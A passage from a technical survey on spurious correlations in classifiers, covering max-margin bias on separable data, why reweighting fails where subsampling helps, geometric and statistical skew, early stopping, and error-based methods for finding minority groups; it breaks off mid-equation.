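Most of the results so far concern regression, where the training loss has a minimum that the model can reach. A linear classifier that separates its training data has no such minimum, because scaling up its weights always lowers the loss. As a result, the classifier uses different features, and the obvious remedy, counting rare examples more heavily in the loss, doesn't work.

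### Logistic loss and the max-margin classifier

A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ for an input x. For a label y of 1 or −1, the margin of an example is y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which approaches zero as the margin grows but stays positive.

If some w classifies every training example correctly, the data are separable, and doubling w lowers the loss on every example. Without a penalty, the weights therefore grow without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent the direction of the weights converges to that of the max-margin classifier, the linear separator with the largest distance to the nearest training point. Convergence is very slow, with an error that shrinks only logarithmically.

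This is because for large margins the loss is close to e^(−margin), so the examples with the smallest margins soon account for nearly all of it. Lowering the loss then means raising the smallest margin relative to the size of the weights. Equivalently, the max-margin classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights among all classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, which makes it the counterpart of the minimum-norm solution in regression.

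Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a factor, usually the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that small groups count as much as large ones. On separable data, this has no effect on the final classifier. Multiplying e^(−margin) by c is the same as subtracting log c from the margin, so a weight of 100 subtracts only 4.6, which is negligible once the margins are in the hundreds.

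### A model with memorization

Sagawa and colleagues used this fact to explain why large models can have a high worst-group error even after reweighting. Each example in their model has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both equal to 1 or −1. The attribute agrees with the label in the majority groups and disagrees in the minority groups. One core and one spurious feature carry noisy signals of the two:

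x_core ~ N(y, σ_core²),  x_spu ~ N(a, σ_spu²).

The input also has N noise coordinates, each with mean zero and variance σ_noise²/N, so an example's noise vector has a squared length of about σ_noise² however large N is. When N is much larger than the number of examples n, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the model's weights can then correct the model's output on that example and leave its output on every other input almost unchanged. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorization.

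For this kind of data, the linear classifier with the lowest worst-group error ignores the spurious feature. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) gives a short proof for two features with equal noise. A positive or negative weight on the spurious feature lowers error in the groups where the attribute has one relation to the label and raises it in the others, which always include the worst group. With σ_core² = 1, the classifier that uses only the core feature has 16% error in every group.

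Since the core feature is a noisy signal of the label, ordinary training would use the spurious feature even with unlimited data. Reweighting the four groups to count equally should prevent this, because the attribute then carries no information about the label and the best classifier for the reweighted data uses only the core feature.

Theorem 1 shows that this works without the noise coordinates and fails with enough of them. The failure half assumes that

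- the majority share is at least 1 − 1/2001,
- there are at least 100 minority examples,
- σ_core² ≥ 1,
- σ_spu² ≤ 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples,
- σ_noise² ≤ n_maj/600².

Then, for every N above some threshold, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, compared with 1/2 for random guessing. The reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4 when N = 0, the majority share is 1 − 1/2001, σ_core² = 1, σ_spu² = 0 and data is unlimited.

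These conditions are extreme. They imply at least 200,000 training examples and a spurious feature whose noise has a standard deviation of about 0.06 or less.

### Why memorizing the minority is cheaper

The proof compares the sums of squared weights that different strategies need. If an example's margin falls short of 1 by m, correcting it through its noise vector adds about m²/σ_noise² to the sum.

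A classifier that uses only the spurious feature gives the majority a sufficient margin and has to memorize only the minority. Its sum of squared weights is at most a constant plus a multiple of n_min/σ_noise², where n_min is the number of minority examples. A classifier that uses only the core feature treats all groups alike, but noise in that feature leaves a fixed share of all examples short of the required margin. Its sum of squared weights is at least a multiple of n/σ_noise². If the minority is small enough, the classifier that uses the spurious feature therefore has the smaller sum. The full proof extends the comparison to classifiers that use both features.

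One can solve for the weights when n is large, N is much larger than n, σ_core² = 1 and the spurious feature has no noise. The noise coordinates then matter only through the penalty for memorization, which leaves only the core and spurious weights to choose.

| Majority share | Core weight | Spurious weight | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 70% | 0.66 | 0.28 | 28% | 8% |
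| 80% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 39% | 4% |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.68 | 58% | 1.4% |
| 95% | 0.47 | 0.84 | 79% | 0.3% |

The classifier already does worse than chance on the minority at a majority share of 90%, well below the theorem's 99.95%. Its average error on the training mix is only 7%, compared with 16% for the core-only classifier, so it would score better in a test on data with the same mix.

### The Gaussian simulation

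Sagawa and colleagues also simulated a setting without explicit noise coordinates. The input had d = 100 core coordinates with noise variance 100 and 100 spurious coordinates with noise variance 1. The training set had n = 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. The model was a logistic regression on random features, each computed from the input by taking its dot product with a random vector and setting negative results to zero, so the model was not linear in the input. They made the model larger by adding random features, and they used reweighting throughout.

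The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data. For the largest models, worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, though their average error was lower than that of small models. Averaging 100 coordinates, each with noise variance 100, leaves a noise variance of 1, so the 90% row of the table above describes nearly the same problem, and its 58% error is close to the simulated 55%. Small models had worst-group errors above the 16% achievable with the core features, partly because they had too few random features to represent the input well.

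In further simulations testing the proposed cause, the largest models had the lowest worst-group error when the spurious coordinates contained only noise or when the groups were of equal size. With the core noise held fixed, small models outperformed large ones only if the spurious coordinates were at least as informative as the core ones. Increasing model size therefore raised worst-group error only when the data had both a large majority and a fairly clean spurious signal.

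A strong ridge penalty also lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models, whereas in regression a penalty created reliance on the spurious feature. The penalty has a different role here. It keeps the margins finite, so the example weights still affect the solution, and it prevents the model from fully memorizing the training data. Without reweighting, a strong penalty did not help.

### Why subsampling helps

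Subsampling discards majority examples at random until all groups have the same size. Like reweighting, it balances the data in expectation, but it leaves most of the data unused. Yet in the simulation, larger models did better on the worst group with subsampling and worse with reweighting.

The norm comparison explains why reweighting and subsampling differ. Reweighting changes how much each example contributes to the loss, but the max-margin classifier must still meet the margin constraint for every majority example, so using the core feature requires the same norm as before. Subsampling removes most of those examples and the norm they add. In the table, this moves the problem from the 90% row to the 50% row, where the spurious weight is zero. Sagawa and colleagues found the same contrast on image data.

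Discarding examples also leaves less information about the core feature. The table assumes so many noise coordinates that this loss does not show, but with a moderate number of features, the loss can be the larger effect.

### When reweighting works

Reweighting fails only in the limit of long training on separable data with an exponentially decaying loss. Later work has relaxed each of these conditions.

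If training stops early, the margins are still small and the loss weights matter. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) derives this in a two-layer linear model with large and small classes, without spurious features. Ordinary training learns to tell the large classes apart first and the small ones last, with a delay that grows with the imbalance. Loss weights proportional to the inverse square root of class size make the model learn all the distinctions at about the same rate, though both versions end at the same outputs.

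*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) gives importance weights a lasting effect by replacing the loss's exponential tail with a polynomial one, so that the loss behaves like margin^(−α) for large margins. Multiplying this loss by c is the same as dividing the margin by c^(1/α), and the effect of this rescaling does not fade as the margins grow, unlike that of a shift by log c. In image experiments, weighting with this loss gave significantly higher accuracy than weighting with the usual loss, and making the weights more unequal than standard could help further.

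The remaining case is data that the model cannot separate. It arises when people keep a trained network's features and refit only its last, linear layer on a modest amount of new data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse this with two Gaussian classes of unequal size and squared loss. Let π be the share of the smaller class and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight on the smaller class that equalizes the two error rates is

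(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ),

provided δ is below 2π. The first term is the usual inverse-frequency weight, and the second corrects for having few examples per feature. For π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 but the correct one is 7. If δ exceeds 2π, no finite weight equalizes the errors.

If the class means in the same example lie two standard deviations from their midpoint, their formulas give an error of 5.5% for the best weighting and 9.1% for subsampling. Subsampling discards 60% of the data there, which is harmful when examples are scarce. It therefore outperforms reweighting only for models large enough to separate the data. Stromberg and colleagues study unequal classes, not spurious features, so these numbers do not apply directly to minority groups.

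### An objection to noisy core features

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur object that examples like this one make failure too easy to produce. If the core feature is noisy, even the best classifier for the training distribution uses the spurious one, just as in regression. In many real tasks, however, the core features are enough to determine the label. For example, a cow's shape is enough to identify it, but networks still use the grass in the background.

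The objection is weaker against the reweighted version, where the best classifier ignores the spurious feature. But the theorem depends on the noise in the core feature. If one removes that noise and keeps 300 minority examples with σ_noise² = 1, the max-margin classifier has a spurious weight below 0.001, because the core feature then gives every example the same margin and there is almost nothing to gain from memorization.

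To find causes that remain in easier tasks, Nagarajan and colleagues impose five constraints, each of which excludes a known way to fail:

1. The core features determine the label completely.
2. Their distribution is the same in training and testing. Otherwise test examples could simply lie closer to the true boundary than any training example did.
3. Given the label, the core and spurious features are independent. This excludes data in which, say, the two always add up to the label, so that their sum separates the classes by a wide margin. It also excludes Khani and Liang's construction, in which the spurious feature is a function of the core ones.
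4. There is one spurious feature, and in training it takes only two values, −B and B. With many weak spurious features, their sum could match the label on every training example and leave no minority.
5. Core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates. If one coordinate held the sum of both, a classifier could not use its core part without the spurious part.

The Gaussian regression model from the earlier sections violates several of these assumptions, even in its core-determined form, because its core and spurious features remain correlated given the label.

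The simplest data that satisfy all five have a core feature equal to y and a spurious feature equal to By for most examples and −By for the rest. The inputs then take only four values. A classifier with weights w_c and w_s gives the majority a margin of w_c + Bw_s and the minority a margin of w_c − Bw_s. For both to be at least 1, w_c must be at least 1 + B|w_s|, so the smallest sum of squares has w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. The max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature even if 99.9% of the examples are in the majority. (Gradient descent stopped after a finite time does not, an effect that Nagarajan and colleagues call "statistical skew".)

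### Geometric skew

The argument so far leaves out a property of realistic core features that Nagarajan and colleagues observed in images of handwritten digits. They computed a large set of random features from the images and fitted max-margin classifiers to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. With more training images, the classifiers needed larger weights to give every image a margin of 1. The researchers report this as an observation, and suspect it happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult images.

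Let w_all be the shortest core-only weight vector that gives every training example a margin of 1, and w_min the shortest that does so for the minority alone. Because the minority contains few examples, w_min is much shorter than w_all. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in length geometric skew.

It makes a mixed strategy attractive. Take B = 1, put a weight of 1 on the spurious feature and add 2w_min on the core features. The spurious feature alone gives the majority a margin of 1. It gives the minority −1, which the core part raises to 1. The sum of squares is 1 + 4‖w_min‖², if one assumes that w_min does not misclassify majority examples. Any classifier with a spurious weight w_sp below 1 has to obtain a margin of at least 1 − w_sp from the core features on every example, which requires weights of length at least (1 − w_sp)‖w_all‖. The max-margin classifier cannot be longer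 than the mixed strategy, so

w_sp ≥ 1 − √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²)/‖w_all‖.

If w_all is long, this is roughly 1 − 2r, where r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖. The informal version of their theorem states a weaker lower bound along with an upper one:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

The upper bound holds because the core weights must offset the spurious feature's harm to the minority, which requires them to have length at least (1 + w_sp)‖w_min‖. At r = 0.1, the informal lower bound on w_sp is 0.37 and the derived one is about 0.8. At r = 0.8, neither lower bound is informative, but the upper bound is 0.25. As the spurious correlation strengthens, the minority shrinks, r falls and w_sp approaches 1. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers a margin by about 2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error.

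### How the two explanations relate

Sagawa and colleagues' explanation requires memorization and a noisy core feature. Nagarajan and colleagues' explanation requires neither, and it holds for any number of parameters as long as the model separates the data. But both explanations depend on how large the weights must be to fit the minority group, compared with how large they must be to fit all the data.

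In the memorization model, the squared length of a core-only separator grows in proportion to the number of examples, so this model also has a geometric skew. If the spurious feature is noise-free and one counts the noise coordinates as core features, the derivation above applies unchanged. For σ_core² = 1 and one minority example in 2,001, it gives a spurious weight of at least 0.93. Noise in the core feature is one reason larger samples need larger weights, and difficult images are another. Whether one or both of these operate in a real network is an empirical question.

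Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, point out that the bounds on w_sp do not show which data distributions produce a skew. They attribute the skew to the tails of the distributions. A max-margin boundary is equally far from the outermost points of the two classes, and a larger group usually has more extreme outliers. For example, the largest of 100 draws from a standard Gaussian is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. Majority examples therefore reach further towards the boundary than minority ones and tilt it.

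They prove that if the gap between these extremes exceeds twice the strength of the spurious signal, apart from small corrections, the max-margin classifier converges to the one that would be best without the minority group. In this case, subsampling lowers the worst-group error because it gives all groups similar extremes. Uniform distributions have no tails, so the extremes of large and small groups coincide, the max-margin classifier converges to the one that uses only the core feature, and subsampling does not help. Group imbalance alone is therefore not enough to make the classifier rely on the spurious feature. The proof requires the signal in the core feature to grow with the sample size so that the data stay separable.

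### Models with fewer parameters than examples

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that maximizing the margin causes shortcut learning even in models that are not overparameterized. They extend the four-point example by adding Gaussian noise coordinates and giving the spurious feature a large scale B. The core feature still equals the label exactly.

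Their Theorem 1 applies when the minority is less than a tenth of the data. If B and the number of features relative to the minority's size are both large enough, the spurious feature contributes more to the max-margin classifier's output than the core feature does. A large B lets the classifier use the spurious feature with a small weight, and the noise coordinates let it memorize the minority with small weights. The conditions can hold with fewer features than examples, because the core feature separates the data regardless of the number of features.

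In an experiment with 300 features, 1,000 examples, B = 10 and a 90% majority, logistic regression fitted the training data perfectly, but its test accuracy was about 90% on the majority and 30% on the minority. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the max-margin solution, which seems doubtful. Their theorem leaves its constants unspecified, and under a standard approximation for Gaussian noise, the exact max-margin classifier for these settings relies almost entirely on the core feature. With only 300 features, memorizing about 100 minority examples would require too large a weight norm. More likely, training was still far from the max-margin solution, which is possible even after 50,000 passes through the data because convergence is as slow as Soudry and colleagues showed.

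As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose losses that push all margins towards the same value instead of rewarding ever larger ones. They prove that, in their model with fewer features than examples, any linear classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the core feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) argues that the max-margin bias cannot be the only cause, since networks trained with squared loss, which also favours equal margins, still learn shortcuts. The two results are compatible because, with more features than examples, many weight vectors give equal margins, and Khani and Liang showed that the smallest of them generally uses the spurious feature.

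### Classifiers other than max-margin

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that in some settings no loss or algorithm can find a better separator than the max-margin one. Their training data come from two environments with the same core signal. The spurious signal has full strength in one environment and a different strength in the other, and the test measures the highest error over all strengths of the spurious signal, including reversed ones.

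For suitable signal strengths and a high enough dimension, they show that any learning rule whose classifier separates the training data by a fixed margin, however small, has an error of at least 1/2 on this test with 99% probability. This holds even if the rule is given the environment each example came from. There is a classifier that separates the data and ignores the spurious signal, but the data do not contain enough information to find it.

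The proof starts from the fact that in high dimensions, any part of the weight vector outside the span of the training examples is almost certainly unrelated to the core signal. The rest of the vector is a weighted sum of the examples. To separate the data, this sum must include many examples from the environment with the full spurious signal, and each adds some of that signal to the weights. If the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the core signal, it dominates the weights.

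In the same settings, a two-stage method that does not require separating the training data achieves arbitrarily low error. The result also limits losses with polynomial tails, since they too lead to separating classifiers. It holds even when the environments are equally large, provided the spurious signal in the second environment is close to zero and the core signal is sufficiently weak. Equal group sizes in Sagawa and colleagues' sense are a stronger condition, because they entirely remove the correlation between attribute and label.

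## Theory of which feature is learned first

The max-margin classifier and the minimum-norm solution describe where training would end if it ran forever. In practice, training stops much earlier, when a model can still be relying on a spurious feature that it would eventually stop using. How long the model would take to stop using it depends on the loss and on how much the data vary in different directions.

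### Gradient descent on least squares

Gradient descent starts from some set of weights, here zero, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With very small steps, the weights follow a smooth path known as gradient flow. Let t be the step size times the number of steps. For half the expected squared loss in the basic model, the path satisfies

dw/dt = Σ(θ* − w).

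The distance to the correct weights along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue μ shrinks by the factor e^(−μt) by time t, independently of the other directions. Training learns high-variance directions first because they have larger μ.

In the two-coordinate version, the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. The correct weights (1, 0) are half of one plus half of the other, which gives

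w_c = 1 − ½(e^(−(1+ρ)t) + e^(−(1−ρ)t)),  w_s = ½(e^(−(1−ρ)t) − e^(−(1+ρ)t)).

At ρ = 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. The model quickly learns that the two features together predict the label, but takes nine times as long to learn which of them matters. The losses in the table exclude σ².

| t | w_c | w_s | Loss at ρ = 0.8 | Loss at ρ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
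| 1 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The spurious weight peaks at 0.34 near t = 1.4 and then falls. Someone watching only the training loss might stop training soon after the peak, because more than 90% of the avoidable loss is already gone at t = 1.

The core feature is learned first in this example, because its weight is always above the spurious weight. Each weight initially grows in proportion to its feature's covariance with the label, which is 1 for the core feature and ρ for the spurious one. A larger scale for the spurious feature reverses the order. If X_s is multiplied by 3, the core weight at t = 1 is 0.34, while the spurious weight is equivalent to 0.55 on the original scale. By t = 10, they are 0.97 and 0.03.

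### Early stopping as a ridge penalty

A ridge penalty of strength τ also shrinks the weights along each eigenvector, to a share μ/(μ + τ) of their correct value. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare this share with 1 − e^(−μt) and find that the two behave similarly if τ = 1/t. The expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is then at most 1.69 times that of the ridge weights, for any inputs.

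This bound applies to the total error, and the two methods can differ more in how much they rely on a particular feature. At t = 2, the ratio of spurious to core weight is almost the same for both. Gradient flow gives a core weight of 0.65 and a spurious weight of 0.32, and ridge with the matching penalty of 0.5 gives 0.53 and 0.25. At t = 10, the ratio is 0.07 for gradient flow but 0.17 for ridge. The remaining error in the weights shrinks exponentially in t under gradient flow but only as 1/t under ridge.

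Early stopping matches a ridge penalty exactly if the penalty can differ between directions. Ali and colleagues show that stopping at time t is equivalent to penalizing each eigenvector with strength μ/(e^(μt) − 1), where μ is its eigenvalue. At t = 1 in the example, the penalty is 0.36 for the sum of the features and 0.90 for their difference. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves a similar equivalence for any schedule of step sizes. Early stopping therefore creates reliance on the spurious feature in the same way as a ridge penalty, by keeping the weight small along the low-variance direction that separates the two features.

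### Statistical skew

The spurious weight can behave differently under a loss that never reaches its minimum. The simplest case is the four-point data from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, where the core feature equals the label, the spurious feature is B or −B, and there is no geometric skew. Let p be the majority's share of the examples.

For B = 1 and the loss e^(−margin), which behaves much like the logistic loss, Nagarajan and colleagues solve gradient flow exactly:

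w_c + w_s = ln(1 + 2pt),  w_c − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The left-hand sides are the margins of the majority and the minority. The table gives the resulting ratio w_s/w_c.

| t | p = 60% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The first few training steps cause the model to rely on the spurious feature. While the weights are near zero, every example has nearly the same loss, so each step moves the weights in the direction of the average of label times input. This average is 1 for the core feature and (2p − 1)B for the spurious one. At p = 90% and B = 1, the spurious weight initially grows at 80% of the core weight's rate.

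As the majority's loss falls, the minority counts for more, until the two groups' effects on the spurious weight cancel. This happens at w_s = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 at p = 90% and 2.30 at p = 99%. The spurious weight rises towards this value and never decreases, so the ratio falls only because the core weight continues to grow logarithmically. Least squares does much better on the same four points. At p = 90% and B = 1, its weights match the first table in this section exactly, and the ratio at t = 10 is 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the exponential loss.

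Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this statistical skew appears in any data that satisfy their five constraints, provided the core features have the same distribution in the majority and the minority. Up to constants, the ratio of the spurious part of the output to the core part lies between

ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))]/ln t and ln[p/(1 − p)]/ln t.

Both bounds are zero at p = ½ and rise with p, so a stronger correlation makes the decay slower.

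At B = 1, the skew causes no errors on the four points, even if the correlation reverses completely, because the core weight always exceeds the spurious weight. Errors appear if the spurious feature is both reversed and sufficiently larger at test time than in training. At p = 99% and t = 100, just over 1.5 times its training size is enough.

Reweighting corrects this skew, but not geometric skew. Multiplying the minority's loss by p/(1 − p) makes the groups count equally from the first step, so the spurious weight stays at zero throughout training.

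### Clusters of unequal size

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon extend the eigenvector account to data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. They study linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear step between them. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. For very wide linear networks, the kernel is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs, so the network's outputs follow the same path during training as a linear model's.

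Each cluster is Gaussian, with its own mean and share of the data, and its variance is the same in every direction. Let v be the within-cluster variance, averaged over the data. Each eigenvalue is v plus a term for how far the cluster means extend along its eigenvector, weighted by cluster size (Proposition 3.1). Directions that point towards large clusters therefore have large eigenvalues, and the network learns them faster.

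Adding noise of variance v to each coordinate turns the four-point data with B = 1 into such clusters. The majority clusters are centered at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the minority clusters at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). When p = 90%, the eigenvalues are 1.8 + v for the majority direction and 0.2 + v for the minority direction.

Proposition 3.2 gives the weights after training to convergence with squared loss. In this example, the weight along the majority direction is 1.8/(1.8 + v) of its noise-free value, and the weight along the minority direction is 0.2/(0.2 + v) of its noise-free value. Without noise, both fractions are 1 and the spurious weight is zero. At v = 0.5, they are 0.78 and 0.29, giving a core weight of 0.53 and a spurious weight of 0.25. Noise of variance 0.5 on both features produced the same weights in the regression model, for the same reason. The best linear predictor itself uses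 the spurious feature, so longer training does not help.

Increasing the within-cluster variance v thus narrows the gap in learning speed but widens the gap in final weights. At v = 0.01, the model learns the majority direction 8.6 times as fast as the minority one, but their final shares are nearly equal, so a feature that is learned much faster need not dominate the trained model. At v = 5, the model learns the majority direction only 1.3 times as fast, but its final share is 6.9 times that of the minority direction. The product of the two ratios is always p/(1 − p), which is 9 here.

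Lim and colleagues list as a related limitation that a longer cluster mean raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight. This seems to be mostly a matter of units, because the output at the cluster's centre is the weight times the length of the mean, and that product also rises with length if the cluster means are perpendicular.

### Why controlling the margin is not enough

One of Puli and colleagues' margin-controlling losses adds a penalty of (λ/2)f² to the logistic loss, where f is the model's output. Lim and colleagues show in Corollary 3.3 that as λ grows, the ratios between the weights approach those of the least-squares solution.

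This happens because a strong penalty keeps every output near zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line, log 2 − yf/2. Minimizing this line plus (λ/2)f² is the same as fitting the target y/(2λ) by least squares. The outputs are tiny, but the decision boundary is the least-squares one. In the example with v = 0.5, that boundary still depends on the spurious feature, with a weight ratio of 0.46. If the original loss is the squared loss, the penalty rescales the weights without changing the boundary.

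Puli and colleagues' proof assumes a core feature with no noise, so it does not cover this case. Margin control can remove the reliance on the spurious feature that comes from the max-margin solution, but not the reliance that comes from noise in the core feature.

### How the favoured group changes during training

The results so far compare two directions within one population. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) study subpopulations that can differ in size, variance and labelling rule. The data form two Gaussian clusters with opposite means, and within each cluster the label is the sign of a linear function of the input. They train a linear model on squared loss by stochastic gradient descent, using a new example for each update, so the model cannot memorize. When the number of features d is large, a few quantities describe the whole training process, such as the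 alignment of the weights with each labelling rule and with the line between the clusters. Jain and colleagues prove that these quantities follow deterministic equations and solve them exactly.

In their model of spurious correlation, the data form two clusters with the same labelling rule, size and variance, but one contains mostly positive examples and the other mostly negative ones. Cluster membership alone predicts 90% of the labels in their example. The variance is 16.1 along the spurious direction, which is the line between the clusters, and 0.1 in every other direction. The weights therefore align with the spurious direction after about 0.12d examples. They begin to turn towards the true rule only after about 20d and eventually align with it almost perfectly. As in the two-coordinate example, a model trained with squared loss eventually unlearns the spurious feature if the core features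 determine the label.

The outcome changes if the groups have different rules, because a single linear model can't fit both exactly. Suppose first that both clusters are centred at zero and their rules are similar. The group with the larger variance initially improves faster, roughly in proportion to its standard deviation. With small learning rates, the group with the larger product of size and standard deviation eventually has the lower error. A group with 20% of the data and twice the other's standard deviation would improve about twice as fast at first but end with the higher error, since 0.2 × 2 is less than 0.8 × 1.

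If the clusters are also far apart, the model goes through an earlier phase in which it uses the different mix of labels in each cluster. This tends to favour the larger, less variable group. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, a group with 75% of the data and one-fifth of the other's variance has the lower error at first, then the higher, then the lower again. Two-layer networks trained on altered images of digits showed the same reversals. On CIFAR-10 images, changing the relative size of the groups made almost no difference until late in training, as the theory predicts. Because of the reversals, the group with the higher error in an audit could depend on when training stopped.

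### When minority examples are early mistakes

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for a model to get the minority wrong at the start of training. They use a simplified version of the spiked covariance model, in which a few strong directions stand out from the rest of the data. Here there is one core direction of strength β_c and one spurious direction of strength β_s, and separate parts of a very wide network process them. Averaged over random starting weights, the margins initially grow at the rates

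½(β_c + (2p − 1)β_s) for the majority and ½(β_c − (2p − 1)β_s) for the minority.

Their Theorem 1 follows directly. If (2p − 1)β_s > β_c, training begins with a period in which the minority's expected margin is negative and its loss is above log 2 (the loss of an output of zero), while the majority's loss is below log 2. To meet this condition, the spurious feature must be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core one with a 95% majority, and more than five times as strong with a 60% majority. The theorem does not establish how long the period lasts.

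The four-point data fit this model with β_c = 1 and β_s = B². At B = 1, the condition fails however small the minority is. This agrees with the exact solution, in which the minority's margin is positive from the first step. But at p = 99% and t = 100, the spurious weight is two-thirds of the core weight, so a linear model can rely heavily on a spurious feature without ever misclassifying a minority example.

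### Methods that look for early mistakes

Several methods use early mistakes to find minority examples when nobody has labelled the groups. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a first model briefly, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model that gives those examples more weight. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for a method that uses the group labels of all training examples. Liu and colleagues left open why briefly trained models rely so consistently on spurious correlations. The condition above is one possible explanation, and it also indicates when to expect that they won't.

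The inference fails if the core feature is about as strong as the spurious one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel tested this in *Complexity Matters* (2024) with "staircase" functions. Networks learn these functions one term at a time, so they learn the core and spurious features at overlapping times. To measure how well the examples flagged by an early model matched the true minority, they divided the number of examples in both sets by the number in either. This score stayed below 0.5, and retraining with the flagged examples upweighted did not improve worst-group accuracy. The method did find the minority when the spurious feature was much simpler, which they argue is typical of the usual benchmarks. Its success on those benchmarks may therefore overstate how well it works elsewhere.

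Even when the condition holds on average, it can fail for individual examples. Fazla and Hashemi extend their model to let feature strengths vary between examples, so a minority example with a clear core feature or a faint spurious one can have a positive margin from the start. For example, a waterbird photographed against an indistinct patch of land might be classified correctly even early in training.

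Many early mistakes also come from outside the minority. The first model in *Just Train Twice* flagged 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the flagged set. Roughly half the set must have been waterbirds on water, which belong to the majority. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model misclassified them because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit came from correcting the class imbalance.

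Wrong labels are more harmful. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) notes that the flagged set can include annotation errors, and proposes removing outliers from it before the second round of training. Suppose the spurious attribute agrees with the true label in 95% of examples, and an early model predicts from that attribute alone. If 1% of labels are wrong, correctly labelled minority examples make up 84% of the model's mistakes. If 25% are wrong, they make up 14%, and the second model learns mostly from wrong labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that the Coloured MNIST benchmark contains 25% label noise by design.

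*Just Train Twice* also depends on when the first model stops training. On Waterbirds, it worked well when that model trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse outside that range. A model stopped too early makes mistakes that do not yet reflect the spurious feature, and one stopped too late has fitted the minority too. In Jain and colleagues' results, the group with the most mistakes can also change in between. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and other settings using a small validation set with group labels. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.5%, lower than without the method.

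Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids choosing a stopping time by training to convergence. The method applies a fixed perturbation to each training input and flags examples whose predicted class changes. The reasoning is that the model classifies the majority with a shared rule but fits minority examples one by one, which makes their predictions more fragile. Rebalancing the data with these flags raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. The four-point solution suggests that minority predictions could be more fragile even without memorization. At p = 90% and t = 100, the model classifies every example correctly, but the margin is smaller for the minority than for the majority (3.0 versus 5.2).

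## Linear and nonlinear models on the same kind of data

The results so far used a linear model and varied the data, the loss or the length of training. Training nonlinear models on the same kind of data shows how much of the theory depends on linearity.

### Data that separate predictivity from availability

Hermann and colleagues designed data for comparing linear and nonlinear models. They distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). In their terms, the core feature is the more predictive of two features and the shortcut is the more available one.

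Each example has a label y, equal to 1 or −1, which generates two hidden features, the shortcut z_s and the core feature z_c. Within each class, the features are Gaussian with means yμ_s and yμ_c, variance 1 and covariance 0.6. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which its sign matches the label, which depends only on its mean. A predictivity of 90% requires a mean of 1.28, and 85% requires 1.04.

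The model does not see the hidden features directly. Its input has 100 coordinates and equals

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

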